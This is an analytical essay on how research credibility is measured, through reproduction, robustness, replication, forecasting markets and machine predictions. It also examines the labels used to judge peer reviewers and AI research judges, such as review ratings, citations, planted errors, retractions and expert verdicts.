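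Whether a result could be reproduced depended heavily on what the authors had shared. The Center for Open Science reports that 77% of papers with both data and code were precisely reproduced, compared with 11% of papers whose data the analysts had to rebuild from public sources. A failure can therefore mean that the instructions were incomplete or the analyst made a mistake, even though the published number is correct. For the 62 claims that more than one team tried to reproduce, Miske and colleagues chose among the teams' results by rules that favoured successful reproduction as much as possible.

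The choice of denominator matters even more. About 105 papers reproduced at least approximately, which is 74% of those tested but only 17.5% of the 600. The lower figure is the right one for a reader who wants to know how much of the literature anyone can verify. It would be a bad basis for rating reviewers, because it counts papers with missing data as papers with wrong results. The amount of missing data also varies widely by field, since authors supplied data for 54% of the political science papers and 3% of those in education.

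### Other analyses of the same data

Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, took one claim from each of 100 studies. At least five analysts per claim received the data and tested the claim in whatever way they thought best. In total, 457 analysts carried out 504 analyses. They reached the original conclusion in 74% of them, found no effect or no clear answer in 24%, and found the opposite effect in 2%.

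They agreed less about the size of effects. On Cohen's d, which measures the difference between groups in standard deviations, 34% of the estimates were within 0.05 of the original and 57% were within 0.20.

Turning several analyses into one label per paper requires a threshold. For 34 of the 100 claims, every analyst supported the original conclusion, and for 80, more than half did. A reviewer who had approved all 100 papers would therefore have an accuracy of 34% if the threshold were unanimity and 80% if it were a majority.

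Incompetence among the analysts is unlikely to explain the disagreement, since those who rated their own expertise higher agreed with the original results no more often. These figures may even understate the range of reasonable analyses, because the analysts had seen the original paper and may have been influenced by it, and because Aczel and colleagues left out studies whose results they had failed to reproduce in an initial screening.

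Checks like these no longer need hundreds of people. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences using large language models*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave the AI model Claude Opus 4.7 the paper, claim and data from each of 180 SCORE studies and had it analyse each study five times. It produced no usable effect size for 11 studies. Among the rest, it reached the original conclusion in 80%, and its average estimate was within 0.05 of the original in 24%.

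Human analysts had also worked on 82 of these studies. The model reached the original conclusion in 95% of them and the humans in 83%. The higher figure doesn't show that the model was more accurate, because the original conclusion may be wrong and the humans had more freedom to choose a different approach. The share of estimates within 0.05 of the original was still 24% when the model did not see the methods section, and 22% when it saw only the abstract. The model was apparently not following the published method very closely, so its results are closer to a test of robustness than of reproducibility. A journal could still use the model to screen every submission that comes with data, and ask a person to look at the discrepancies.

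### The same question with new data

Replication is the most expensive check, and it comes closest to what most readers want to know. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, matched 1,500 eligible papers with research teams who had the skills and resources to repeat the studies. The teams completed replications of 274 claims from 164 papers. Some collected new data, while others used existing data that the original authors had not.

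By the usual criterion, a replication succeeds if it finds a statistically significant effect (a p-value below 0.05) in the same direction as the original. Of the 274 claims, 151 (55%) met this criterion. Because some papers contributed many claims, Tyner and colleagues mainly report a figure that gives each paper equal weight. A paper with two successes out of three counts as two thirds of a success, which gives a total of 80.8 out of 164 papers, or 49.3%. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

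A failed replication doesn't prove that the original claim was false. The usual objections are that the new study was too small, that conditions had changed, or that the replicators designed it badly. SCORE addressed all three, but some better than others.

The strongest answer is to the objection that the replications were too small. A study's power is its chance of finding a significant result if the effect has a given size. The median replication had 99.6% power to detect the effect reported in the original study. Average power was 97% for replications with new data and 87% for those with existing data. If all the original estimates had been exactly right, about 93% of the papers should have replicated. Only 49% did, and small samples can't explain the difference.

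Some of the failed replications may still have missed a real effect, because many of the original estimates were probably too high. SCORE tested only positive results, and a study that overestimates an effect by chance is more likely to get a positive result. With 545 participants, the median for the replications, a study will almost certainly detect a correlation of 0.25 but will miss one of 0.10 about 35% of the time. If replication results are used as labels for whether there is any effect at all, they will therefore be wrong about 35% of the time for a real effect that small, but only 2.5% of the time when there is no effect.

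Changed conditions are harder to deal with. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. A replication today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on what the original claim was about, which the original authors may never have said. SCORE's teams used the original materials where they could and recorded how their studies differed from the originals. This lets readers judge the differences, but it can't show whether an effect that is absent now was present in 2009. Whether it was present then hardly matters to somebody deciding whether to rely on the claim today, but it matters a lot to a reviewer who approved the paper in 2009 and now has the failed replication counted against her.

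To guard against poor design, each team submitted its plan to an independent editor and reviewers, including an author of the original study if one was willing. The team then registered the plan publicly before starting, and other project members checked the finished report. Most original studies face less strict controls. Tyner and colleagues still warn against treating the outcomes, including successes, as "sacrosanct". A replication can repeat the original study's flaws along with its result, as would happen with a new group of students walking to an exam.

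### Thirteen definitions of success

The 49.3% also depends on the definition of success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria to their results and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The same two studies can pass one test and fail another. Suppose, for example, that the original study found a correlation of 0.25 among 206 people and the replication found 0.10 among 545. These are SCORE's medians, although no actual pair of studies need match them. The table shows the two most lenient criteria, the usual one and the two strictest.

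| Criterion | The replication succeeds if | Papers covered | Success rate | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis | both studies combined show a significant effect in the original direction | 153 | 74.8% | Success |
| Small telescopes | its effect is not significantly smaller than one the original study had a 33% chance of detecting | 157 | 69.3% | Success |
| Significance and direction | it finds a significant effect in the original direction | 164 | 49.3% | Success |
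| Bayes factor | its data favour an effect over no effect by more than 10 to 1 | 157 | 35.5% | Failure |
| Replication's interval | its 95% confidence interval contains the original estimate | 157 | 28.6% | Failure |

Meta-analysis pools the two studies. In the example, the combined correlation is 0.14, which is clearly significant with 751 people. The test is lenient because it counts the original study, which was positive by design, as evidence for its own finding. A strong original result can make the combined result significant even if the replication found no effect.

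The small-telescopes test checks whether the original study could have detected an effect as small as the replication's. With 206 people, the original study had a 33% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.11. The replication's correlation of 0.10 is not significantly smaller, so the replication passes. A small, imprecise replication also tends to pass, because an imprecise estimate is rarely significantly smaller than the correlation it is compared with.

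The Bayes factor compares how well the replication data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. With 545 people, the data in the example fit the two possibilities about equally well, far short of 10 to 1, even though the replication's p-value of 0.02 sounds convincing.

Under the last criterion, a replication succeeds only if its interval contains the original estimate. Here the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.18, which excludes the original 0.25, so the replication fails even though it found a significant effect in the right direction. A replication that found a much larger effect would fail too. Replications with larger samples have narrower intervals, so this test becomes harder to pass as the evidence improves, unless the original estimate was almost exactly right.

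The rates vary partly because the criteria apply to different subsets of papers, but this can't explain the gap between the highest and lowest rates. Even if the 11 papers missing from the meta-analysis row had all failed and the seven missing from the bottom row had all passed, the rates would still be 70% and 32%. The subset matters much more for the correspondence test, a criterion that leaves out inconclusive comparisons. It gave a rate of 45% but covered only 108 papers, and the rate over all 164 could have been anything from 30% to 64%.

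For people who forecast replications, the choice of criterion can decide who looks competent. Consider a pessimist who gives every paper a 30% chance and an optimist who gives every paper 70%. Their average Brier scores would be:

| Success rate | Always 30% | Always 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 28.6% (replication's interval) | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 49.3% (significance and direction) | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 74.8% (meta-analysis) | 0.39 | 0.19 |

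Neither forecaster knows anything about individual papers, yet each can look far better than the other depending on the criterion. A forecasting project therefore has to name its criterion in advance, just as a question about economic growth has to name the data release that settles it. Requiring a significant effect in the same direction as the original is reasonable if the claim is only that an effect exists. A government that wants to know whether a policy is worth its cost needs a criterion that includes the size of the effect. Meta-analysis seems a poor choice for rating reviewers in any case, because it includes the original result, which they had already seen when they gave their opinion.

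### What a cheap check can say about replicability

Rerunning an analysis costs much less than repeating a study, especially now that a language model can do much of the work. If the papers that reproduce were also the ones that replicate, rerunning the analysis could replace repeating the study.

Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, compared SCORE's three checks and found only weak relationships among them. Their abstract lists correlations of 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23 without matching them to pairs of checks, and the match makes a practical difference. Suppose both checks give yes-or-no answers, half of all papers replicate and 74% reproduce. Each of the three figures would then have a different meaning for an editor:

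| Correlation between reproducing and replicating | Chance of replicating if the paper reproduces | Chance if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 59% | 25% |
| −0.04 | 49% | 53% |
| −0.23 | 43% | 69% |

In the first case, a failure to reproduce would be a useful warning. In the second, it would not help predict replication, and in the third it would suggest that a paper was more likely to replicate. Even in the most favourable case, a correlation of 0.30 accounts for only 9% of the variance in outcomes, so the best forecasts based on a reproducibility check would lower the average Brier score only from 0.25 to about 0.23.

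Comparing disciplines gives little reason to expect a strong positive link between replication and reproducibility. Education had the highest replication rate (63%) but the lowest reproducibility rate (25%), while economics had the lowest replication rate (43%) and nearly the highest reproducibility rate (70%). However, the education figures come from very few papers, and a pattern across fields may not hold within them.

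Abatayo and colleagues also warn that the correlation between robustness and reproducibility is probably wrong, because whether SCORE checked a claim's robustness depended partly on whether its results had reproduced. Suppose 70 papers reproduce and 56 of them are robust, while 30 do not reproduce and 12 of them are robust. The correlation is 0.39. If a screening step removes all but five of the 30, leaving two robust papers and three fragile ones, the correlation falls to 0.24. It falls because fewer papers that failed to reproduce remain, even though the share of robust papers is still 80% among those that reproduced and 40% among those that did not.

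A weak correlation is not surprising, because reproduction catches errors in reporting and calculation, and a result without such errors can still be due to luck. Editors have good reason to run the check anyway, since nobody should publish a table that doesn't match the data. But it would be a mistake to record a successful reproduction as evidence that the reviewers who approved the paper were right about its claim.

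### Asking people which studies will replicate

Asking people for predictions is another way to save money. SCORE had two teams collect forecasts for the same 3,000 papers. Replication Markets paid people to answer surveys and to trade in prediction markets. The repliCATS project asked groups to assess each claim, discuss it and give estimates, which it combined mathematically. The *repliCATS-SCORE* dataset contains five studies that used this procedure.

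*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) compared the forecasts with 37 high-powered replications. Across each team's several ways of combining its forecasts, the median accuracy was 73% for Replication Markets and 68% for repliCATS. Both had a median AUC of 0.76, which means that in 76% of pairs of one claim that replicated and one that failed, the claim that replicated had the higher forecast.

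These forecasts are useful, but 37 outcomes are too few to rank the methods. The gap of five percentage points is about two papers, and the 95% interval for an accuracy of 73% is roughly 57% to 85%. The organisers had expected to beat 80%, according to their recruitment post, *Help forecast study replication in this social science*, which put the accuracy of four earlier markets at about 75%.

The outcomes are even less adequate for rating individual forecasters. Someone who forecast 100 randomly chosen papers out of the 3,000 could expect about one of them to be among the 37 with results. SCORE tested whether crowds can predict replications, but its data aren't enough to identify which members of the crowd to trust next time.

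### Paying for forecasts that nobody will check

Replication Markets had to motivate people to forecast 3,000 claims even though almost all of them would never be replicated. Dreber (2019), in *You are invited to join Replication Markets*, told prospective participants that an independent team would choose about 200 claims at random for testing. Each claim therefore had about a 1 in 15 chance of being tested, and nobody could tell in advance which ones would be chosen.

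As with a proper score, rare tests don't spoil the incentive for honesty, as long as the market refunds every trade in untested claims. If a share pays $1 when a claim replicates, anyone who thinks the chance of replication is above 60% expects to profit from buying at 60 cents, however rare the tests are.

The small chance that a claim will be tested reduces the reward for effort. If an hour spent on the paper would add $15 to a trader's winnings on a tested claim, and one claim in 15 is tested, that hour is worth $1 on average. The project offered just over $100,000 in prizes, or about $33 per claim, shared among all its forecasters. Organisers can supplement the prizes by paying for survey answers immediately, using surrogate scoring, which treats other participants' answers as noisy labels.

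In practice, which studies SCORE repeated depended partly on feasibility. A trader who realised this could have concentrated on cheap online experiments and skipped studies that followed families for ten years. If the feasible studies were also more likely to replicate, the best price for a claim would be its chance of replicating *given that someone tests it*, much as forecasters should allow for the chance that a question gets annulled.

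Johannesson, Camerer and colleagues tried using forecasts to choose which studies to replicate. In their "decision market", 162 social scientists traded on 41 online experiments, knowing that the project would replicate the 12 with the lowest prices and the 12 with the highest. This directs money to the claims that traders are most confident about, but it also discourages them from correcting some errors. Someone who thinks that a study priced at 20% has a 50% chance of replicating could push the price up to 50%, but the study might then no longer be among those chosen for replication, and her trade would earn nothing. Replicating some of the middle-priced studies at random would restore part of her reward.

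### Forecasts since SCORE

Other recent forecasts by people gave similar results. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to predict whether 28 classic experiments in social psychology and decision-making would replicate. Market prices implied that 70% would and survey answers implied 65%, but only 57% did. The correlation with the outcomes was 0.43 for market prices (95% interval 0.07 to 0.69) and 0.26 for survey answers. If the market's excessive optimism could be removed, its correlation would correspond to a Brier score of about 0.20. That is clearly better than the 0.23 from the most favourable reading of a reproducibility check, but Chandrashekar and colleagues are right that an actual replication is far more informative.

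Expertise seems to help in predicting whether a study will replicate. For *Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention*, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2022) paid 405 online workers to read extracts from 89 psychology papers and forecast whether the findings would replicate. The workers understood much of what they read, and 92% of their answers about the number of participants were correct. But their average forecast was above 50% for every paper, and only 36 of the 89 had replicated. If a forecast above 50% counts as predicting replication, they were right for 40% of the papers. Their forecasts also didn't rank the papers that had replicated above those that hadn't, so correcting for optimism would not have helped. Laypeople had done better in an earlier experiment, with an accuracy of 59% when experts wrote short descriptions of the studies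 for them, and 67% when they also saw a summary of the strength of the evidence.

Machines did badly at predicting replication in SCORE itself. *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* (Rajtmajer and colleagues, 2026) describes three systems, including one in which software agents traded in an artificial market. The developers had plenty of human judgements but few replication results, so they designed the systems to predict what human experts would say about each claim. The systems matched the general distribution of the experts' judgements modestly well but could not tell claims that replicated from claims that failed. Any proxy label carries this risk, because a system can learn to imitate the experts' average confidence without learning what made their judgements useful.

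The Center for Open Science then ran a public contest in three rounds. In the first, ten teams forecast 132 SCORE claims, and none beat the score of 0.25 that comes from always forecasting 50% (*Predicting Replicability Challenge*, 2025). The center then released the outcomes as training data. In the second round, the best model from each of 15 teams beat 0.25 on 130 new claims. According to *Predicting Replicability Challenge: Rounds 1 and 2*, the median AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.66, and the top models matched or exceeded earlier attempts to predict these claims, depending on the comparison.

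The third round drew its claims from a different project, on health behaviour. Only eight of the 15 teams beat 0.25. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* shows that claims the models rated higher still replicated more often, with 61% replicating in the top fifth and 29% in the bottom fifth. The second-round figures were 78% and 33%. But the probabilities were less accurate, and claims with the highest forecasts replicated much less often than predicted.

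The center suggests that the teams had got used to a replication rate of about 55%, whereas the rate in the third round was 46%. That can be only a small part of the explanation, because forecasting nine points too high on average adds just 0.008 to a Brier score. Chance may have played a larger role. The round had only 41 outcomes, so the average score of a model whose forecasts are mostly around 30% or 70% has a standard error of about 0.03. Many of the teams on either side of 0.25 are probably indistinguishable.

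*Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* gives the center's target for a practical tool as a Brier score consistently below 0.20. Until models meet that target on claims from unfamiliar projects, their forecasts are better used to choose which studies to repeat than to replace the results of repeating them. A journal that uses the forecasts this way should also repeat studies from a random sample of the papers the models rate highly.

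## What peer reviewers are measured against

Replicating studies is too slow and expensive a way for a journal to learn which of its reviewers to trust. Most reviewers will never see a replication of any paper they reviewed. Journals, conferences and researchers therefore judge reviewers by other measures, which differ in how long they take, how they go wrong and what kind of reviewer they favour.

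| Label | Typical delay | Main source of error | Reviewer it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of the review | Weeks | Raters like length, and authors like praise | Wordy and lenient |
| Citations | Two to seven years | Topic, fame and acceptance itself affect them | Backs popular work |
| Planted errors | None | They may not resemble real errors | Lists many flaws |
| Retractions | Years, if they come at all | Most wrong papers never get one | Almost everyone |
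| Other experts' verdicts | Days or weeks | Experts disagree and share blind spots | Thinks like the panel |

### Ratings of the review

The quickest way to judge a reviewer is to ask somebody to rate the review. Many funding agencies do this routinely, and some keep the ratings on the reviewer's record. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh et al., 2023) tested how reliable such ratings are at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference. Its 7,740 volunteers completed 24,638 evaluations of 9,870 reviews. They included authors rating the reviews of their own papers, other reviewers of the same paper, the "meta-reviewers" who oversee the process, and outsiders who knew the subject.

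The study included a randomised trial of whether raters prefer long reviews. The researchers padded ten reviews with material that added nothing, such as the paper's own abstract or a second copy of the summary, which raised the average length from 268 to 755 words. Each of 458 outside evaluators rated either the original or the padded version of one review. On a 7-point scale, the originals averaged 3.73 and the padded versions 4.29. Padding raised ratings most on whether the review covered all the required aspects of the paper.

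Authors had a different bias. They gave higher ratings to reviews that recommended accepting their paper, but this alone proves little, because the reviews recommending rejection might really have been worse. Goldberg and colleagues therefore compared pairs of reviews that the same author had rated for the same paper, one favourable and one not. They kept a pair only if it met two conditions:

- The longer review was at most one and a half times the length of the shorter.
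- At least two people other than the authors had rated each review, and their average ratings for the two were within one point of each other.

In the remaining 418 pairs, authors rated the unfavourable review 1.4 points lower on average. The control uses the outsiders' ratings as a proxy for true quality, so errors in those ratings weaken it. Authors also know their own papers best and may spot misunderstandings that outsiders miss, which could justify part of the gap, but probably not all of it. If a conference relied on authors' ratings, a reviewer who recommended rejection three times out of four would score about 0.7 points lower than an equally careful one who did so once in four.

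Even without these biases, the ratings are noisy. Two evaluators who rated the same two reviews ranked them in opposite orders 28–32% of the time, excluding ties. If evaluators make mistakes independently, a 30% disagreement rate means each ranks a pair correctly about 82% of the time. But a shared preference for longer reviews makes evaluators agree more often, so measuring agreement can't detect this preference.

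The study also split the variation in ratings into the quality that all evaluators perceive (shared quality), each evaluator's leniency, and their personal opinion of the particular review. It estimated that only about a third of the variance in an outsider's rating reflects shared quality. Averaging the ratings of eight outsiders would raise this to about 80%, but the reviews in the study had an average of 2.5 ratings each. Padding a review raised its rating by about three quarters of a standard deviation of shared quality, which is a large effect, and anyone can now generate such text in seconds. The participants were volunteers, and their ratings had no consequences. Consequences might make evaluators more careful or give them a reason to cheat.

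### Citations of accepted and rejected papers

Citations take longer to arrive, but they come from people who had no part in the review. The best-known test began at NeurIPS in 2014, when the programme chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, sent a random tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, and each would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Seven years later, in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence checked how often other researchers had cited the conference's submissions. They used the logarithm of the citation count so that a few heavily cited papers would not dominate the result.

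Cortes and Lawrence found that the correlation between review scores and citations was 0.05 among the 414 accepted papers, which is indistinguishable from zero. It was 0.22 among the 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers that they could trace. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but poor at identifying good ones.

The second half of that conclusion is doubtful, because accepted papers all have high scores and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) gives this as the likely explanation for the 0.05, and a rough calculation supports it. Suppose scores and log citations are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.25 across all submissions, and the conference accepts the quarter with the highest scores. The correlation would then be about 0.13 among accepted papers and 0.19 among rejected ones.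 Both figures are within the margins of error of the measured correlations (roughly ±0.10 for accepted papers and ±0.07 for rejected ones). The data are therefore compatible with reviewers who predict citations weakly and about equally well for strong and weak papers.

The reviewers' confidence in their own reviews had a correlation of 0.25 with the citations of accepted papers, and predicted them better than the reviewers' scores did. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing both makes reviewers confident and attracts citations. If so, a conference that rated its reviewers by citations would reward a taste for clear writing, which is a good quality but not the same as recognising sound research.

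A newer study, *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026), avoids the narrow range by looking only at rejected papers. It uses 10,625 rejected submissions to ICLR, another machine-learning conference, which publishes its review scores. Wang asked which papers the conference should have added with 10% more places. Papers with the highest average scores later ranked 7.75 percentile points higher on citations than papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer, which did about as well as papers drawn by lottery. Reviewers' scores contain some information about later citations, but most of it seems to be in the average. A lone enthusiast is sometimes right, but a citation record would seldom be long enough to show which reviewers are right repeatedly.

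Wang could verify later citations for only 69.8% of the eligible rejected papers, which is another case of selective labels. The problem is worse in research funding, where many studies relate scores to results only for funded projects.

### When acceptance causes citations

Reviewers also influence the citations that would be used to judge them. *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023) suggests that a competitive conference makes its papers more visible and more credible, whatever their quality. Suppose a paper would get 30 citations if accepted and 20 if rejected, and that 25 or more counts as a success. Olga recommends acceptance and Pavel recommends rejection. The paper will succeed if the editor sides with Olga and fail if the editor sides with Pavel, so whichever reviewer persuades the editor will appear to have been right.

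Rejected papers can still do well. *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (2021) found many highly cited papers among those that ICLR had rejected, and the most cited paper that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 has more citations than all but two of those it accepted. These cases don't show how much acceptance helps a paper, and neither does the 2014 experiment, because NeurIPS accepted every paper that either committee had chosen.

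Ideally, journals would accept some borderline papers at random to test this. Card and DellaVigna (2020), in *What Do Editors Maximize?*, found a substitute in the records of four leading economics journals. Some editors invite authors to revise and resubmit more readily than others, so similar papers have different chances depending on who handles them. Suppose two editors receive similar submissions, but the strict one accepts 10 in 100 and the lenient one accepts 15. If the strict editor's 100 submissions average 20.5 citations and the lenient editor's average 21.0, the five extra acceptances produced 50 extra citations, or ten each. Card and DellaVigna used a statistical model based on these differences in leniency to separate the effect of a favourable decision from the editor's skill in choosing papers. After this adjustment, referees' recommendations still strongly predicted citations.

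This removes the effect of acceptance but doesn't make citations a measure of quality. Papers by authors with many earlier publications got more citations than other papers with equally good referee reports. Either the referees had held well-known authors to a higher standard and so undervalued good papers, or fame had inflated the citations, in which case the referees may have been right and the citation counts misleading. Card and DellaVigna asked economists to compare the quality of pairs of similar papers, one by well-published authors and one by less established ones. The answers supported the first explanation more than the second. However, this comparison again depends on expert opinion, and the result may not carry over to machine learning, where fashions change faster.

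### A reviewer trained on citations

If citations are the target, a machine can learn to predict them directly. Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, trained a small language model in two stages. It first learned to write reviews and ratings from 16,861 papers and their human reviews. It then rated 5,567 accepted papers and received a reward for each rating r according to the paper's citation count c:

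reward = 10 − 1.8 × |r − min(10, c/5)|, plus 4 if c > 150 and r ≥ 7.

A paper with 50 or more citations therefore deserves a 10, whatever is in it.

The test used 2,365 papers that a conference had rejected and another outlet later published. For the 1,000 most cited of these, the model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.776 with citations, compared with 0.492 for the human reviewers' ratings. An editor could not reproduce this test, because nobody knows at submission which rejected papers will be cited most. On all 2,365 papers, the model's correlation was 0.612. Even this larger group excludes more than three quarters of the rejected papers, because Rasool and colleagues found no later publication for them.

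Using rejected papers that were later published creates another problem. The reviewers rated the rejected version, but the citations went to the published one, which the authors may have improved in response to the reviews. If a reviewer rejected a paper and explained how to fix it, her advice may have increased the citations that are then used as evidence that she was wrong to reject it.

The choice of target also favours the model. It trained on citations, but nobody asked the human reviewers to predict them. Simple statistical baselines using information such as topic, year, venue and authors reached 0.53, so a model can beat the human score on this test without much insight into research. The model read only the opening part of each paper, and removing the body text changed its correlation by less than 0.04. It must therefore have ranked papers mostly by their titles and abstracts, which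 can show whether a subject is popular but not whether the experiments were sound. Age doesn't fully explain the model's lead, because among papers from 2024 alone it scored 0.69 and the humans 0.42.

Some of the published figures are hard to reconcile. The human ratings averaged 5.32 for the most cited tenth of the 1,000 papers and 5.06 for the least cited tenth, with no steady trend in between. If reviewers' average ratings typically differ by about a point from paper to paper, this implies a correlation of about 0.05, far below the published 0.492. The model also scored 0.79 on a random fifth of the 2,365 papers, which is much too far above 0.612 to be due to chance. The model may well predict citations better than reviewers do, but these discrepancies leave the size of its advantage uncertain.

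The model would have rescued few papers. Of the 211 most cited, it rated 20 at 7 or higher, while human reviewers rated three that highly. Rasool and colleagues acknowledge that training and testing the model on citations is circular, and they recommend the score only as an optional flag for editors. That seems right, because if a journal relied on the score for decisions, authors would rewrite their abstracts to raise it, and papers with low scores would get less exposure and so fewer citations.

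General-purpose models have done less well at a similar task. *TastyBench* asked them to predict which of two papers would gather citations faster, and found them quite bad at it. Its developers suspect that citations are a flawed measure of research taste.

### Papers that change a field's direction

Citations show how much other researchers used a paper, but a paper can be useful without changing what anyone works on. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Huang, 2026) tries to measure such changes for 36,113 ICLR submissions. The method follows chains of citations in both directions to give each paper two positions, one based on the work it builds on and one based on the work that builds on it. The further apart the two positions are, the more disruptive the paper.

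Review scores had almost no relation to this measure, with correlations between −0.005 and 0.005, and accepted papers were no more disruptive on average than rejected ones. This is compatible with the 0.492 for human reviewers in the ReviewGuard test, which drew on papers from many of the same conferences, because the two studies used different targets. Huang's measure has a correlation of only 0.30 with citations per year, so a reviewer could easily be fairly good at predicting one and useless at predicting the other.

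A correlation near zero can also mean that the measure is poor. Huang could calculate it for only 62% of the papers, using only citations between ICLR submissions, and most of the papers missing from the citation records had been rejected. The measure identified highly cited papers well, but when a language model labelled 50 papers as disruptive or not from their abstracts, the measure matched those labels no better than chance. That test is weak, because it contained only nine disruptive papers and the labelling model often disagreed with itself. The measure also ranks influential papers low if later work stays close to their sources, and it placed one prize-winning paper on image-generation methods at the 26th percentile. The near-zero correlation is a reason not to assume that reviewers can spot a change of direction, but it would be a bad basis for giving any of them a lower rating.

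### Errors that somebody planted

Neither kind of impact shows whether a reviewer can find mistakes, which many editors would consider the main part of the job. One way to test this is to put known errors into a manuscript and count how many the reviewer reports. The list of errors is ready before the review begins, and the reviewer cannot influence it.

In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, Schroter and colleagues (2008) sent 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, three test papers, each with nine major errors and five minor ones. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 major errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third, and training made little difference.

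Researchers can also use planted errors to test the other labels. Goldberg and colleagues describe a 1998 study in which editors rated reviews of a fictitious manuscript with known flaws and gave somewhat higher ratings to reviewers who had reported more of them. Editors' ratings therefore reflect substance to some degree, despite the preference for padding.

Language models are easier to test in this way, because they can read any number of altered papers. For *ReviewerGPT?*, Liu and Shah (2023) wrote 13 short computer-science papers with one deliberate error in each, and GPT-4 found seven of the errors. Errors in real papers were much harder to find. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son et al., 2025) collected 83 published papers with 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model tested, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of the errors, and only 6% of the problems it reported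 were among those 91. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these figures are a poor guide to current ones. The 6% may also be too low, since an error nobody had noticed before would have counted as a false alarm.

Counting the errors that reviewers find can favour the wrong reviewer. Suppose Rosa finds that the treatment and control groups were not comparable, recommends rejection and stops reading. Sam misses this, lists four smaller problems and recommends acceptance. Sam has the higher count, but an editor would prefer Rosa's review. A fair test would weight errors by how much they undermine the conclusion. It would also include sound manuscripts, because otherwise a reviewer could do well by objecting to everything.

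Tests with planted errors cannot measure some reviewing skills. The person who plants the errors has to think of them first, so the test favours reviewers who know the standard mistakes over those who can see a new kind. A fabricated dataset may contain no visible error. Planted errors also cannot test whether a reviewer recognises an important idea, which is the skill the citation studies were trying to measure.

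### Retractions

A retraction is an official statement that a published paper is unreliable, so it could serve as a label for a reviewer's mistake, but retractions are rare. Suppose one paper in ten is seriously wrong but journals retract only one in 500. Then even if every retraction is justified, 98% of the wrong papers are not retracted (e0 in the earlier notation). The surrogate correction could account for this if e0 were known, but it would need about 55 times as many papers as perfect labels would.

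Individual reviewers have far fewer. If one in 500 approved papers is retracted, 82% of reviewers who have approved 100 papers will have no retractions. In a group whose approved papers are retracted twice as often, 67% of reviewers will still have none after 100 approvals.

Retractions also take a long time. Steen, Casadevall and Fang (2013), in *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?*, found that retractions in biomedicine came about 33 months after publication on average. That average leaves out the slowest cases because it covers only papers that had already been retracted. Recent papers may still be retracted, so their final outcomes are unknown. Papers reviewed by someone with a long career have also had more time to be retracted than those reviewed by a newcomer.

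Many retractions also have little to do with what a reviewer could have seen. *Misconduct Accounts for the Majority of Retracted Scientific Publications* (2012), by the same researchers, examined 2,047 retracted biomedical papers and attributed about two thirds of the retractions to misconduct, including fraud and plagiarism, and only about a fifth to error. Reviewers without access to the raw data usually have to trust it. Counting retractions against reviewers would therefore mostly measure luck, though it makes sense for an editor to reread the reviews of a retracted paper to see whether anyone raised the problem.

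### Expert verdicts as labels for AI judges

When no outcome is available, the usual label is the opinion of other experts. AI developers rely heavily on such labels because they want models that can judge research ideas before anyone spends money on them. For example, *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from ICLR submissions and labelled with the reviewers' soundness scores. Any flaws in the reviews carry over to the labels. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that half the variation in a reviewer's quality scores at NeurIPS 2014 was personal opinion, even after correcting for leniency. Averaging three reviewers' scores would reduce that share to about a quarter.

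Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tried to produce better expert labels for proposals in AI safety, a field in which many ideas have no measurable outcome. They had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, write 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers then took part in the following procedure:

1. Four researchers separately score the three proposals for each question from 1 to 5 and state how confident they are.
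2. They split into two pairs. Each pair discusses its disagreements, and each researcher may revise their scores.
3. The benchmark keeps a comparison of two proposals if one researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference becomes the label.
4. No proposal may appear in more than ten comparisons, which leaves 92.

Baig and colleagues estimated how well a human expert would do by comparing the labels with the scores of researchers who had not discussed those proposals with the person who supplied the label. The scores agreed with the labels 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the labels at maximum reasoning effort, but only 48% at low effort. The other models were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

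The 77% measures how often fallible experts agree, not how often either side is right. Suppose that each proposal pair has a correct answer, that the labels and the other researchers are equally reliable, and that their mistakes are independent. Each must then be right about 87% of the time, because 0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77. A perfect judge would also match only 87% of the labels, since it would disagree with every wrong one. Under the same assumptions, a model that matches 60% of the labels is right about 64% of the time. The model would then trail the experts by 23 percentage points in accuracy, compared with 17 in agreement with the labels.

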